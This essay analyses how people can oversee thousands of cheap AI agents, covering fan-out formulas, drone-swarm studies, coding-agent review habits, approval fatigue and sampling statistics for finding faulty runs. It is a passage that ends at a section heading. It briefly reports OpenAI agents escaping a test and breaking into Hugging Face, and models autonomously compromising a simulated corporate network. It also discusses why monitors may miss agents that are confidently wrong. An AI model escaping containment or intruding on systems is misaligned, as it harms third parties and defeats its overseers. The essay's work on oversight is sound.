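# Overseeing large numbers of cheap, replaceable AI agents

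## What changes when AI agents are many, cheap and replaceable?

An AI agent is an AI model that can work through a task in many steps instead of answering one question, using tools that may let it search the web, run code, read files or send messages. Overseeing agents means checking what they do, stopping them when they go wrong, and fixing whatever caused the error. People developed most oversight practices for small numbers of valuable people and machines, such as an employee, an airliner or a bank's main computer. An operator, the person or organisation that deploys agents and can stop them, can now start thousands at once, run each for a few hours and discard it. The older practices suit these agents badly, partly because of how agents work and partly because of what they cost.

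### One model, thousands of instances

A model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, which normally stay fixed while the model is in use. To run the model, a company loads the weights onto servers, which compute each new piece of text from the weights and the context. The context consists of the instructions for one task, the results that tools have returned, and what the model has written so far. Because every task uses the same weights, one set of servers can process many contexts at once, and the company can run more by loading the weights onto more servers.

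An instance is one running copy of a model given a task. Companies mostly say "agents" when they count instances. Many instances can share the same loaded weights, but each has its own context and its own permission to use certain tools. A run is everything one instance does from start to finish on its task. A transcript is the stored record of a run, including actions, tool outputs and, if the operator keeps it, the model's written reasoning. A fleet is all the instances, vehicles or devices that one operator runs on the same model, design or software.

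In a biology project from September 2026, Anthropic's Claude model found an unknown enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists", according to the company's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Researchers had prompted around 950 agents to search a huge DNA database (Bassi, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*), and the search took 21 hours (CNN, October 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). If every agent ran the whole time, that makes about 20,000 agent-hours, or more than two years of continuous work for one agent.

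The other case was ten times larger. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without bound in a finite time. The company divided agents into groups whose members could message one another, and the group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once. They could read a cached version of the internet and run code. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the work on that problem took 2.7 million messages and roughly 130 billion output tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Partway through, OpenAI moved agents from other problems and switched them to a newer version of the model. An agent's weights can therefore change while it works, and a transcript that does not record the switch will mix the behaviour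 of two models.

A smaller effort in the same project, with nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours, settled a related question about fluids without viscosity. In its published prompt for another proof, OpenAI told the model to delegate to as many as 64 agents in parallel, Scientific American reported. Having many agents check one another is a known way to catch false proofs. Mathematics also needs much less supervision, because a correct proof stays correct however the agents behaved while finding it. OpenAI used a further 17 hours of GPT-6 Astra, one of its released models, to put the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer can check. Few other tasks produce results that anyone can verify so completely, and even a perfect proof would not show whether an agent had misused a tool while looking for it.

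Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars". If the total was between $2 million and $9 million, each of the 10,000 agents cost $200 to $900, or roughly $2 to $10 an hour if all of them ran for the full 88 hours. This estimate is crude, because the executives gave no breakdown and the number of agents surely varied, but any single agent was still inexpensive.

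### What close supervision takes for granted

Someone who oversees one agent can read along as it works. Nobody could have done that with the Navier–Stokes group, whose agents exchanged 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, or about eight and a half every second. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 3,000 working years to read the 130 billion tokens. In *It’s the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) argues that human checking works only with "perhaps fewer than ten" agents and wants large swarms outlawed. Davenport offers no measurement to support that figure, but the exact number hardly matters at this scale, because even at ten agents per person the group would have needed a thousand people on every shift. Closely reading a few randomly chosen transcripts would not have been enough either, since the agents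 worked by exchanging messages and one transcript holds only part of the conversation.

People steer large numbers of agents through summaries. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group of agents, then passed them on to other groups. The company wrote that its usual monitoring and isolation stayed in place throughout, but it did not report how many transcripts a person read.

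Close supervision also makes sense only if failures are worth investigating. Investigators may spend years on an airliner crash, and few people think the money is wasted. Investigating a cheap instance's failure seems harder to justify. If a $20 run fails, another attempt costs $20, while an engineer who spends an afternoon reading the transcript costs several hundred dollars. An operator who makes this comparison separately for each failure will leave nearly all of them unexamined.

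Investigating a failure gives the operator knowledge about every other instance running on the same weights, so it is a mistake to value the failure at the price of one instance. Suppose a fault wastes $5 per run. Spending $500 to find it makes no sense for one run, but over 10,000 runs the same fault wastes $50,000. The operator has to pay for at least some investigation to find out whether a failed run is a one-off or a symptom of a general fault.

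Successful work can go unexamined as well. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that the agents in the enzyme search identified 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20 for further study. Screening normally discards most candidates, and nothing suggests that the agents chose badly. But if they had, the evidence would probably be among the 3,480 candidates they dropped, which people have the least reason to check.

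An employee can remember a reprimand. A person can also correct an AI instance by adding an instruction to its context, but the instruction normally disappears when the run ends. The next instance starts from the same weights and standing instructions, and may well make the same mistake. A lasting correction has to change the weights, standing instructions, tools or permissions that the instances share.

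An agent instance can pass information to its replacement. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), a set of notes from an event, describes how Clement Pang, who built a system for coordinating large numbers of agents, "retires" long-running ones. A new agent starts, the two share what they know, and the old one stops. Pang's agents also keep their plans and logs in a shared space outside any one agent's context. Both corrections and errors can persist in these records, so ending the instance that made an error may not remove the error.

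Cheap agents do have advantages for the operator. An operator who suspects a problem with an instance can end it and lose very little. With a complete transcript, the operator can also start several new instances from the same point and see whether the problem recurs.

### Expendable and attritable

The US military already has terms for equipment it is prepared to lose. *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Milonas, Knight and Hundman, 2024) describes a spectrum from expendable equipment, which its users intend to lose, to crewed aircraft, which commanders always plan to get back. Attritable equipment lies in between. Its users mean to recover it and fly it again, but it is cheap enough that they will accept losing some. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), using wording from the Defense Department and the Air Force, describes attritable aircraft as "routinely reusable,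 but built affordably", so that a commander can tolerate putting them at risk.

Milonas and colleagues trace the first official use of "attritable" to a 1999 report on the Predator drone by the Pentagon's testing office. The office called the Predator attritable because each aircraft cost less than $3.5 million, and added that losing one over enemy territory would not compromise sensitive technology. The Air Force has since described attritable aircraft as costing $2 million to $20 million each and lasting for 1 to 100 uses, whereas an expendable aircraft flies once and is certain to be lost.

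"Attritable" has never been defined by a single price, though. The Army uses the word for systems that cost about $501,000 each, according to a Congressional Research Service estimate based on a budget request. In 2023 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have capped the price of an attritable drone in one Air Force programme at $10 million, but the provision did not become law, and a House committee later complained that the definition "remains ambiguous". All these uses imply a willingness to accept the loss, which depends on the commander and the mission as much as on the aircraft.

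An instance that an operator starts for one task and then discards looks expendable by this standard. One that works for days and hands its notes to a successor is a little closer to attritable. The comparison is useful for describing an owner who has accepted the loss of a unit in advance, but it misrepresents what the owner loses. A factory has to replace a downed drone, but when an instance ends, the servers and weights remain, and a replacement can start within moments if there is spare computing capacity.

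The comparison with drones also fails when it comes to faults. If a drone with a cracked propeller crashes, that fault is gone from the fleet. Drones also share designs and software, so a design fault survives the loss of any one aircraft, and the difference is one of degree. But AI instances have almost no individual faults like a cracked propeller. They run on identical weights and differ only in their contexts, their tools and the randomness in how the model picks words. Discarding an instance may get rid of a muddled context, but any fault in the model remains in every other copy. This is one reason many copies can fail in the same way at once.

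The largest gap is that the military terms measure what the owner stands to lose, while an AI instance can harm someone else. The 1999 report's remark about sensitive technology is more helpful here than the price given beside it, because the remark concerned what a lost aircraft would expose. For an AI instance, the matching concern is which systems, passwords and data it can reach. It may harm them while running exactly as its operator planned, and ending it afterwards does not undo the harm.

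### What a $168 run can do

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported attacks by OpenAI models on a simulated company network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network, called Zero Energy, had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with a security firm, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

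GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, at 42.6 hours and $429. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These conditions favoured the attacker, so the result does not show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company. No one lost money, because the test was a simulation, so it is evidence about what a run can reach and not about the size of the damage. It is good evidence that a run costing less than many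 hotel rooms can get through defences that specialists spent months building. Agents did cause damage outside a simulation in July 2026, when OpenAI agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

By comparison, the Air Force's attritable range starts at $2 million, enough to pay for almost 12,000 runs at the median price. The low cost also makes repeated attempts affordable. If GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded only one time in ten, each success would still have cost about $1,700 on average.

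The two Astra models also show that price is a poor guide to danger. The newer one achieved the same result for about 60 per cent less money, so an operator who watched the most expensive runs most closely would have looked first at the slower attacker. An agent's level of access is a better basis for deciding how closely to watch it. An agent confined to a cached copy of the internet can do less damage than one that holds a company's passwords, even if they cost the same per hour.

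## How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers studied this question long before anyone could start thousands of AI agents. They wanted one person to operate several robots at once, and they called the number a person can handle "fan-out". Fan-out depends on how long each robot can work alone and how much attention it needs afterwards.

### The fan-out formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe a simple robot that travels in whatever direction its user gives it and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. The user can ignore it until it stops. Other robots may slow down or drift off course, but a robot generally becomes less effective the longer its user neglects it. A robot's neglect time is how long the user can ignore it before its performance falls below the lowest level they will accept. Its interaction time is how long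 the user then needs to restore its performance.

Suppose an AI agent can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. The whole cycle takes 33 minutes, and the agent uses up 3 of them, which is one eleventh of a person's time. One person can therefore look after 11 such agents, returning to the first just as it needs help again. In general:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = 1 + neglect time ÷ interaction time

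By the same formula, one person can supervise 1,000 agents at 3 minutes each only if every agent can run unattended for 999 times 3 minutes, or about 50 hours. This assumes that the person works all 50 hours without a break. Someone working eight-hour days would need more than six days to attend to every agent once. During the 88 hours of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, a person who never slept could have given three minutes each to only 1,760 of the 10,000 agents.

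Neglect time measures how long an agent keeps doing its task well when left alone, which may be much longer than anyone can safely leave it. A supervisor who checked each agent every 50 hours could arrive a day and a half after a break-in like GPT-6.2 Astra's 15-hour attack on the AI Security Institute's test network, and find that the agent had been working effectively the whole time. Olsen and Goodrich noticed a milder version of the problem. A robot can move quickly towards its target while heading into a dead end, so its progress looks excellent until it has to back out.

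Each interaction also takes longer as the fleet grows, because the supervisor has to decide which agent to look at next. Suppose each agent on the list adds six seconds of scanning to every interaction. The limit in the example falls from 11 agents to 8, and with 1,000 agents, each would have to run alone for about ten weeks between interactions. Software can choose instead, though not always well. If it takes the robots in turn, urgent cases get no priority. Olsen and Goodrich point out that if it ranks them by lack of progress, a robot with a bad wheel will keep coming to the top of the list, even though it may be best to abandon it.

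After picking a robot, the supervisor still has to work out what is happening to it. Olsen and Goodrich thought this probably contributed most to the upper limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. With an AI agent, this means reading enough of the transcript to know what the agent was trying to do and why.

More capable agents can work alone for longer, but this doesn't necessarily let one person supervise more of them, because a longer run usually leaves more work to check. If a person needs one minute to review every ten minutes of an agent's work, a 30-minute run takes 3 minutes to review and a 50-hour run takes 5 hours. In both cases, one person can supervise at most 11 agents. That limit rises only if review time grows more slowly than run time, as it can when a computer can check the result.

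### Problems that wait and problems nobody notices

So far the supervisor has always been free at the moment an agent needed help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula for drones that have to wait. A drone may wait in a queue because its operator is busy with another one, or it may wait because the operator has not realised that anything is wrong. Both delays go into the denominator:

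fan-out = 1 + neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time)

If each agent in the example waits two minutes on average, the limit falls from 11 agents to 7. The table shows how long each agent would have to run unattended for one person to supervise fleets of different sizes. Its figures use the same two-minute average wait for every fleet size, which is optimistic because queues tend to lengthen as a fleet grows.

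| Agents per person | 3 minutes of attention, no waiting | 3 minutes of attention, 2 minutes of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 100 | 5 hours | 8 hours |
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 83 hours |
| 10,000 | 500 hours | 833 hours |

Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction on 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones sent to attack air defences in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that forced a change of plan and the other with 13. Three people worked at each of four levels of computer help. At the lowest level, they had a table of times and targets. At the second, they had a visual timeline, and at the third, the computer also warned of busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds,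 an arrangement engineers call management by exception.

Problems that the operator had overlooked caused 63 per cent of waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones in a queue. When Cummings and Mitchell included the delays, the predicted number of drones per person fell by between 36 and 67 per cent. The smallest drop came under management by exception, the most automated system, where operators still missed problems.

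Extra help could also backfire. The people who received recommendations became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and they struggled to control even four.

Only three people were tested at each level, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, and Cummings and Mitchell warned against applying them to other tasks. The difference between the two kinds of waiting is more useful, because an AI agent that has paused to ask a question can wait in a queue with little harm, while one with an unnoticed problem keeps working.

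Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. With that limit, a supervisor can work for about 23 minutes of each 33-minute cycle, which is enough for 7 agents. A plan that fills all 33 minutes leaves no time for anything unexpected.

### One commander, more than 100 robots

Earlier simulations had found that one person could control from 1 to 12 aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then tested much larger groups in a programme called OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET). At US Army urban training sites, a single "swarm commander" sent mixed groups of flying drones and ground rovers on missions. Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Helping operators track bigger swarms* reports that the largest deployments used up to 250 vehicles, which gathered information in streets where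 buildings interfered with satellite communication.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the workload of one team's commander. Adams explained to Oregon State University that one person cannot drive that many vehicles, so the commander instead selected a "play" and made small adjustments to it, much as a quarterback does in American football. The vehicles had enough autonomy to carry out the play.

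Each exercise lasted several days and added vehicles. Commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes, and in the final exercise, with more than 100 vehicles, they also wore physiological sensors. According to Oregon State University, the researchers' method uses trained models to estimate overall workload and seven specific kinds, including cognitive and visual, from sensor readings.

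Adams said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the commander's workload estimate "did cross the overload threshold frequently", but only for a few minutes at a time. The commander still completed the missions, often in difficult heat and wind. This is much stronger evidence than a simulation with four drones because the vehicles and conditions were real. It shows that one person can direct more than 100 robots, but neither workload nor mission success can establish whether that person would have noticed one robot quietly doing the wrong thing.

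Other OFFSET work relied on similar controls. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a system that its developers tested about every six months over four years, at five urban ranges. In one of the last exercises, they tested whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), the user stood in a virtual-reality scene and marked areas of interest on a tablet, and the robots coordinated among themselves to cover them. The researchers expected this to spare the user from managing each robot, but had not yet tested the user's mental load.

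These results are consistent with the fan-out formula because the commander was attending to groups, not individual robots. A person who directs ten groups of ten robots needs a fan-out of only 10. Similarly, the person in the earlier example could direct 1,000 AI agents as 11 groups of about 91, if each group needed no more attention than a single agent. OpenAI organised its mathematics agents roughly this way.

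The supervisor can no longer see what happens inside each group. When drones carry out a play incorrectly, the supervisor may see them in the wrong street, but an agent that misuses a password may leave no trace in its group's summary.

### How developers supervise coding agents

Software developers were among the first people to supervise AI agents every day. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and 12 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The study is small and leans towards expert users with generous budgets, who are probably better able than most people to supervise agents.

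The developers did much of their oversight before a run began. They set limits, such as lists of things an agent must never delete, and worked out plans with the agent. After the run, they reviewed the results. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and when they did, they mostly glanced at its log. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers split their work into small tasks, so most runs were short and simple.

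Some of the interviews give a rough idea of neglect time in the summer of 2025. One developer said that after 30 minutes or an hour an agent "starts doing random things". Another couldn't get an agent back on track by redirecting it partway through, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Agents have since become far more persistent, so these figures are out of date. But reviewing their work is still difficult, because longer runs leave more to review.

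Reviewing code an agent had written took effort. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues making decisions about the wider system relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Others found the code harder to follow because they had not written it. Each time they asked the agent for a fix, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

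To save time, developers skimmed summaries and lists of changes, treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and accepted code because it passed its tests. They also tended to trust agents most in areas where they knew least. One developer read every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and then released it. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," the developer said.

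All these shortcuts reduce interaction time, so they raise fan-out as the formula calculates it. But the formula has no term for the quality of attention, so a careless ten-second check counts the same as an expert one. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair given the volume of code, but interviews cannot show how many errors went unnoticed.

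Relying on tests is a better shortcut than reading the agent's plan, because tests check the finished code, while a plan written before the run is poor evidence of what happened during it. One developer suggested that people take full responsibility for the tests and stop reading the code altogether. That could save a lot of attention, provided the tests cover everything that matters, including things the agent should not have done.

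### Approving each action

Many agent systems ask a person for permission before certain actions. This works when requests are few, but if 1,000 agents each make one request an hour, a single reviewer has 3.6 seconds per request.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that such arrangements also harm the reviewer, an effect they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve a long series of routine requests stop paying close attention, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". They also get less practice at the underlying work, so they become worse at spotting mistakes in it. The paper builds on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves operators least prepared to step in when it matters most, because it takes over the routine work that kept their skills fresh.

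The paper also warns that developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could reward agents for smooth summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make later approvals even more careless. This is plausible, but the paper only proposes it and does not demonstrate it.

The evidence for the rest is uneven. It is strongest for lapses of attention, which the drone experiment found within half an hour. The evidence for lasting damage to people's skills comes partly from early findings on other activities, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Passi also co-wrote the interview study, which the newer paper cites as evidence of the developers' shortcuts, so the two are not independent evidence.

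Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to supervising agents as they learned to judge search results, because a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, while an agent acts on the user's authority, often as part of a long plan that the user has to keep in mind. They accept that better explanations and logs are part of the solution, but point out that users seldom study explanations closely and that explanations can be wrong. More explanation also gives the reviewer more to read, so it helps only if it replaces something longer.

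Some proposed remedies raise the number of agents a person can supervise, while others lower it. Operators can fix in advance what an agent may do without asking, and can have it finish a unit of work before submitting it for review. Both measures reduce interruptions, so one person can handle more agents. Other remedies deliberately slow the reviewer down, for example by requiring them to record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or to explicitly verify a consequential step before it goes ahead. These measures probably make each review better, but also longer. If the 3 minutes in the original example became 6, the limit would fall from 11 agents to 6. Breaks and shifts also mean paying more people to supervise the same number of agents.

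### A cap on swarms, or people who handle exceptions?

Davenport's proposed ceiling of perhaps ten agents looks reasonable beside these numbers. The worked example gives 7 to 11, and the earlier aircraft simulations reached a maximum of 12. But the agreement depends on how long agents run and how much attention each one needs. A ceiling of ten would be far too high for agents that need help every five minutes, while the OFFSET commanders directed more than 100. Ten is about right as an estimate of how many agents a person can follow closely, but it would be arbitrary as a legal limit for every kind of work.

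People can instead set goals and step in only when something unusual happens. Driverless car companies already use remote staff who respond when a car requests help. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that businesses will soon deploy agents by the thousand and that security specialists do not always recommend a human check. Foster's *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the change as a move from issuing commands to allocating attention.

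This approach has a limit too, because a supervisor who is busy 70 per cent of the time can deal with only 14 three-minute exceptions an hour. With 1,000 agents, each could raise an exception only about once every 71 hours. The exceptions would also have to arrive fairly evenly, and Cummings and Mitchell's model deals only with vehicles that are independent of one another, which AI agents running on the same weights are not. If all 1,000 agents hit the same problem at once, one person would need 50 hours to answer them individually, although a single correction might fix them all if the supervisor realised that the exceptions had a common cause.

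Something also has to recognise the exception. An agent can ask for help when it is stuck, but it may not ask when it is confidently wrong or doing something it should not. Operators therefore use automated monitors, often other AI models. Davenport doubts that agents can police each other, and notes that Google DeepMind researchers who are counting on this admit that how to do it is an important unsolved problem. The objection is strong, because people managing by exception overlooked problems even with only four drones, and nobody will see an exception that no monitor raises.

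Neither side can rely on the number of agents alone. Ten agents with access to a company's payments could need more human decisions than a thousand searching a fixed collection of documents. Limiting how many consequential decisions one reviewer may make in an hour would serve Davenport's purpose better than limiting the number of agents. An operator could still run many agents, but only by hiring enough reviewers or giving the agents less power to do harm.

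An operator could also measure the limit for its own staff. Olsen and Goodrich suggest adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. For oversight, it is better to measure how many mistakes people catch, which Mitchell and colleagues propose doing by planting known errors in agents' work. An operator could combine the two methods by giving each reviewer more agents until the reviewer begins to miss the planted errors. This limit is likely to be lower than the number of agents at which output stops rising, because agents can keep producing work after reviewers have stopped checking it properly.

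## How many runs must be checked to find a fault?

An operator with too many transcripts to read can have a reviewer read a random sample. If a fleet has completed 10,000 runs, for example, reading 200 of them at three minutes each takes ten hours. What the reviewer can conclude depends mainly on how common a fault is, and very little on the size of the fleet.

### The chance of catching a fault

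If a fraction p of all runs has a certain fault, a randomly chosen run is free of it with probability 1 − p. Two chosen runs are both free of it with probability (1 − p)², and n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case the sample includes at least one faulty run, so:

chance of at least one faulty run in n checks = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this formula to the 10,000 runs. The last column solves it for the number of checks needed to have a 95 per cent chance of including a faulty run.

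| Runs with the fault | Faulty runs in 10,000 | Chance that 200 checks include one | Checks for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 500 | over 99.9 per cent | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 87 per cent | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 18 per cent | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 per cent | 29,956 |

Checking 200 transcripts is plenty to find a common fault, but is very unlikely to find a single disaster, such as one agent deleting a customer's records. The 200 are 2 per cent of all the transcripts, so the reviewer has a 2 per cent chance of reading the one that shows the deletion.

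The final figure is larger than the whole fleet because the formula treats the 10,000 runs as a small part of an unlimited supply. A reviewer who cares only about these 10,000 never reads the same transcript twice, so each check leaves fewer transcripts where the fault could be. This lowers the number of checks for a 1-in-1,000 fault from about 3,000 to about 2,600. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single disastrous run among the 10,000, the reviewer must still read 9,500 transcripts, which would take about 12 working weeks.

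The number of checks needed hardly grows with the size of the fleet. About 3,000 will find a 1-in-1,000 fault whether the fleet has completed 100,000 runs or 100 million, so a big operator needs to check only a small share of its runs. But the 100 million runs would contain 100,000 faulty ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of harm per answer. It will produce about one harmful answer a day, but a test of a few thousand queries is unlikely to reveal one.

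An operator can also spread the checking over time. If the fleet completes 10,000 runs every night and the reviewer reads 200 each morning, the reviewer will have read 3,000 after 15 days. These can be counted together as long as nobody has changed the model, instructions or tools. By then the fleet will have completed 150,000 runs, about 150 of them faulty. Sampling will probably find a lasting fault like this eventually, but only after it has done some harm.

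### What a clean sample allows

Often the reviewer finds nothing. To work out how many faulty runs could remain, take the highest fault rate at which a clean sample would still turn up one time in 20, which means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when p is small the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and:

95 per cent upper bound on the fault rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

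By the rule of three, 200 clean checks put the 95 per cent upper bound on the fault rate at about 1.5 per cent, or 150 of the 10,000 runs. The 95 per cent means that if 150 runs were faulty, the reviewer would draw a clean sample only about one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that fewer than 150 runs are faulty, because that chance also depends on how likely faults were before the check.

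Drug researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in the medical literature to 1975 and warns that seeing no cases does not prove that a drug never causes the effect. When a study reports no cases, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for the effect.

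*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives the exact version of this rule for any level of confidence. To show that a fault rate is at most ε, with a chance δ of being wrong, a reviewer needs at least log(1/δ) ÷ log(1/(1 − ε)) clean checks. The paper divides δ by ten when it audits ten systems together. An operator who wants one guarantee to cover ten kinds of fault can do the same, which raises the 3 in the rule to about 5.3. After 200 clean checks, each kind of fault could then affect up to about 265 runs.

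Tests of agents often use far smaller samples. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports 224 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 tasks, such as sorting incident reports and correcting contract prices. The agent caused damage on only one task. But it attempted many of the others just eight times each, and eight runs without damage are consistent with a damage rate as high as 36.9 per cent. Sixteen such runs lower that limit only to 20.6 per cent. (The paper's intervals are slightly stricter than the rule of three.) *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes audits for AI research agents, calculates that an audit of 96 runs has only a 62 per cent chance of catching something that happens in 1 per cent of runs. An auditor who wants 99 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent needs 459 runs without a single case.

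### Runs nobody can pick and faults nobody recognises

All these figures assume that the reviewer chooses runs at random and recognises the fault on reading it. Neither is easy to guarantee.

A sampling frame is the set of runs from which a reviewer can draw a sample. If an agent crashes before saving its transcript, or someone runs it on a machine that keeps no logs, that run is missing from the frame and can't be sampled. Privacy rules can also exclude runs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They left out temporary chats, business customers, conversations with attached files and all traffic from OpenAI's coding agent, and they accept that their rates best describe the conversations that remained. The excluded traffic probably includes some of the most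 consequential work.

Copies of a model tend to fail together, but the formula still holds for a finished batch because the reviewer selects transcripts at random. It is less safe to assume that the next batch will have the same fault rate.

Imperfect reviewers are easier to allow for. If a reviewer recognises a fraction s of the faults they read, each check finds a fault with probability s × p, and the chance of at least one find in n checks is 1 − (1 − s × p)^n. A reviewer who misses half the faults needs twice as many checks. In the worked case, 200 clean checks by that reviewer would be consistent with up to 300 faulty runs instead of 150, and the chance of catching the single disaster would drop to 1 per cent.

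*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) makes this calculation for people who audit tests of AI agents. To rule out a flaw in 5 per cent of transcripts, an auditor needs 59 clean transcripts if the reviewer catches every flaw and 119 if the reviewer misses half. One of the paper's AI reviewers, based on GPT-5.4, caught 93 per cent of cases where an agent could pass by guessing, but only 25 per cent of cases where the instructions left the form of the answer unclear. These percentages are rough because few transcripts contained confirmed flaws. The people whose judgements were used to score the AI reviewers may also have missed some flaws.

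Some faults leave few signs in a transcript for any reviewer to recognise. While developing their AI reviewers, Mohl and colleagues put the solution to a task where the agent could find it. Agents often ignored the solution and attempted the task honestly, sometimes failing, so the flaw was rarely clear from a transcript even though it was present in every run.

Measuring how much a reviewer misses requires screening many transcripts when faults are rare. Mohl and colleagues recommend using about 100 confirmed faulty transcripts, which means screening around 1,000 if one in ten is faulty, or 100,000 if one in 1,000 is. Planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues propose for testing tired reviewers, takes much less work. But planted errors can be too obvious. When Mohl and colleagues told agents to reveal that they had seen the solution, the AI reviewers flagged almost every case.

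### Accepting a batch with some faults in it

In the 1920s Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed acceptance sampling, a way to decide from a small sample whether a buyer should take a large batch of goods. The method became common during the Second World War, and many civilian industries adopted the tables of sampling plans in an American military standard, MIL-STD-105. The military cancelled that standard in 1995 and directed buyers to its newer standard, MIL-STD-1916, and to a civilian equivalent.

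A sampling plan applies to a lot, the batch the buyer accepts or rejects as a whole. The sample size is the number of items an inspector examines, and the acceptance number is the largest number of defective items the sample can contain for the lot to pass. The producer's risk is the chance that the plan rejects a good lot, and the buyer's risk is the chance that it accepts a bad one.

In the worked case, the lot is the 10,000 runs and the sample size is 200. Suppose the operator can tolerate faults in 1 per cent of runs, wants to reject batches with faults in 5 per cent, and sets the acceptance number at 5. A batch with 1 per cent faulty runs then fails less than 2 per cent of the time, and a batch with 5 per cent passes about 6 per cent of the time. Between those rates the result is less predictable, and a batch with 3 per cent passes about 44 per cent of the time.

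This works well for faults whose costs add up. If each faulty run wastes $5, a batch with 150 faulty runs costs the operator $250 more than a batch with 100, and occasionally accepting the worse batch does little harm. An operator who knows both risks can choose the cheapest plan that keeps them low enough.

This method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. With an acceptance number of 5, the batch would pass even if the sample included the one run that deleted a customer's records. Lowering the number to zero would not solve the problem, because the reviewer would still miss that run 98 per cent of the time. The operator would also reject 87 per cent of batches in which a tolerable 1 per cent of runs had small faults. It is better to set a separate rule for each kind of fault, with a generous acceptance number for wasted effort and an acceptance number of zero for destroyed data. Even then,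 a clean sample is almost no evidence that no run in the batch destroyed data.

A factory can also send a bad lot back before anyone uses it, but an agent may have already sent emails or changed a database by the time anyone reads the transcript. The operator can hold back code or documents until the batch passes, but this doesn't undo actions the agents took on live systems.

### Checking the risky runs more often

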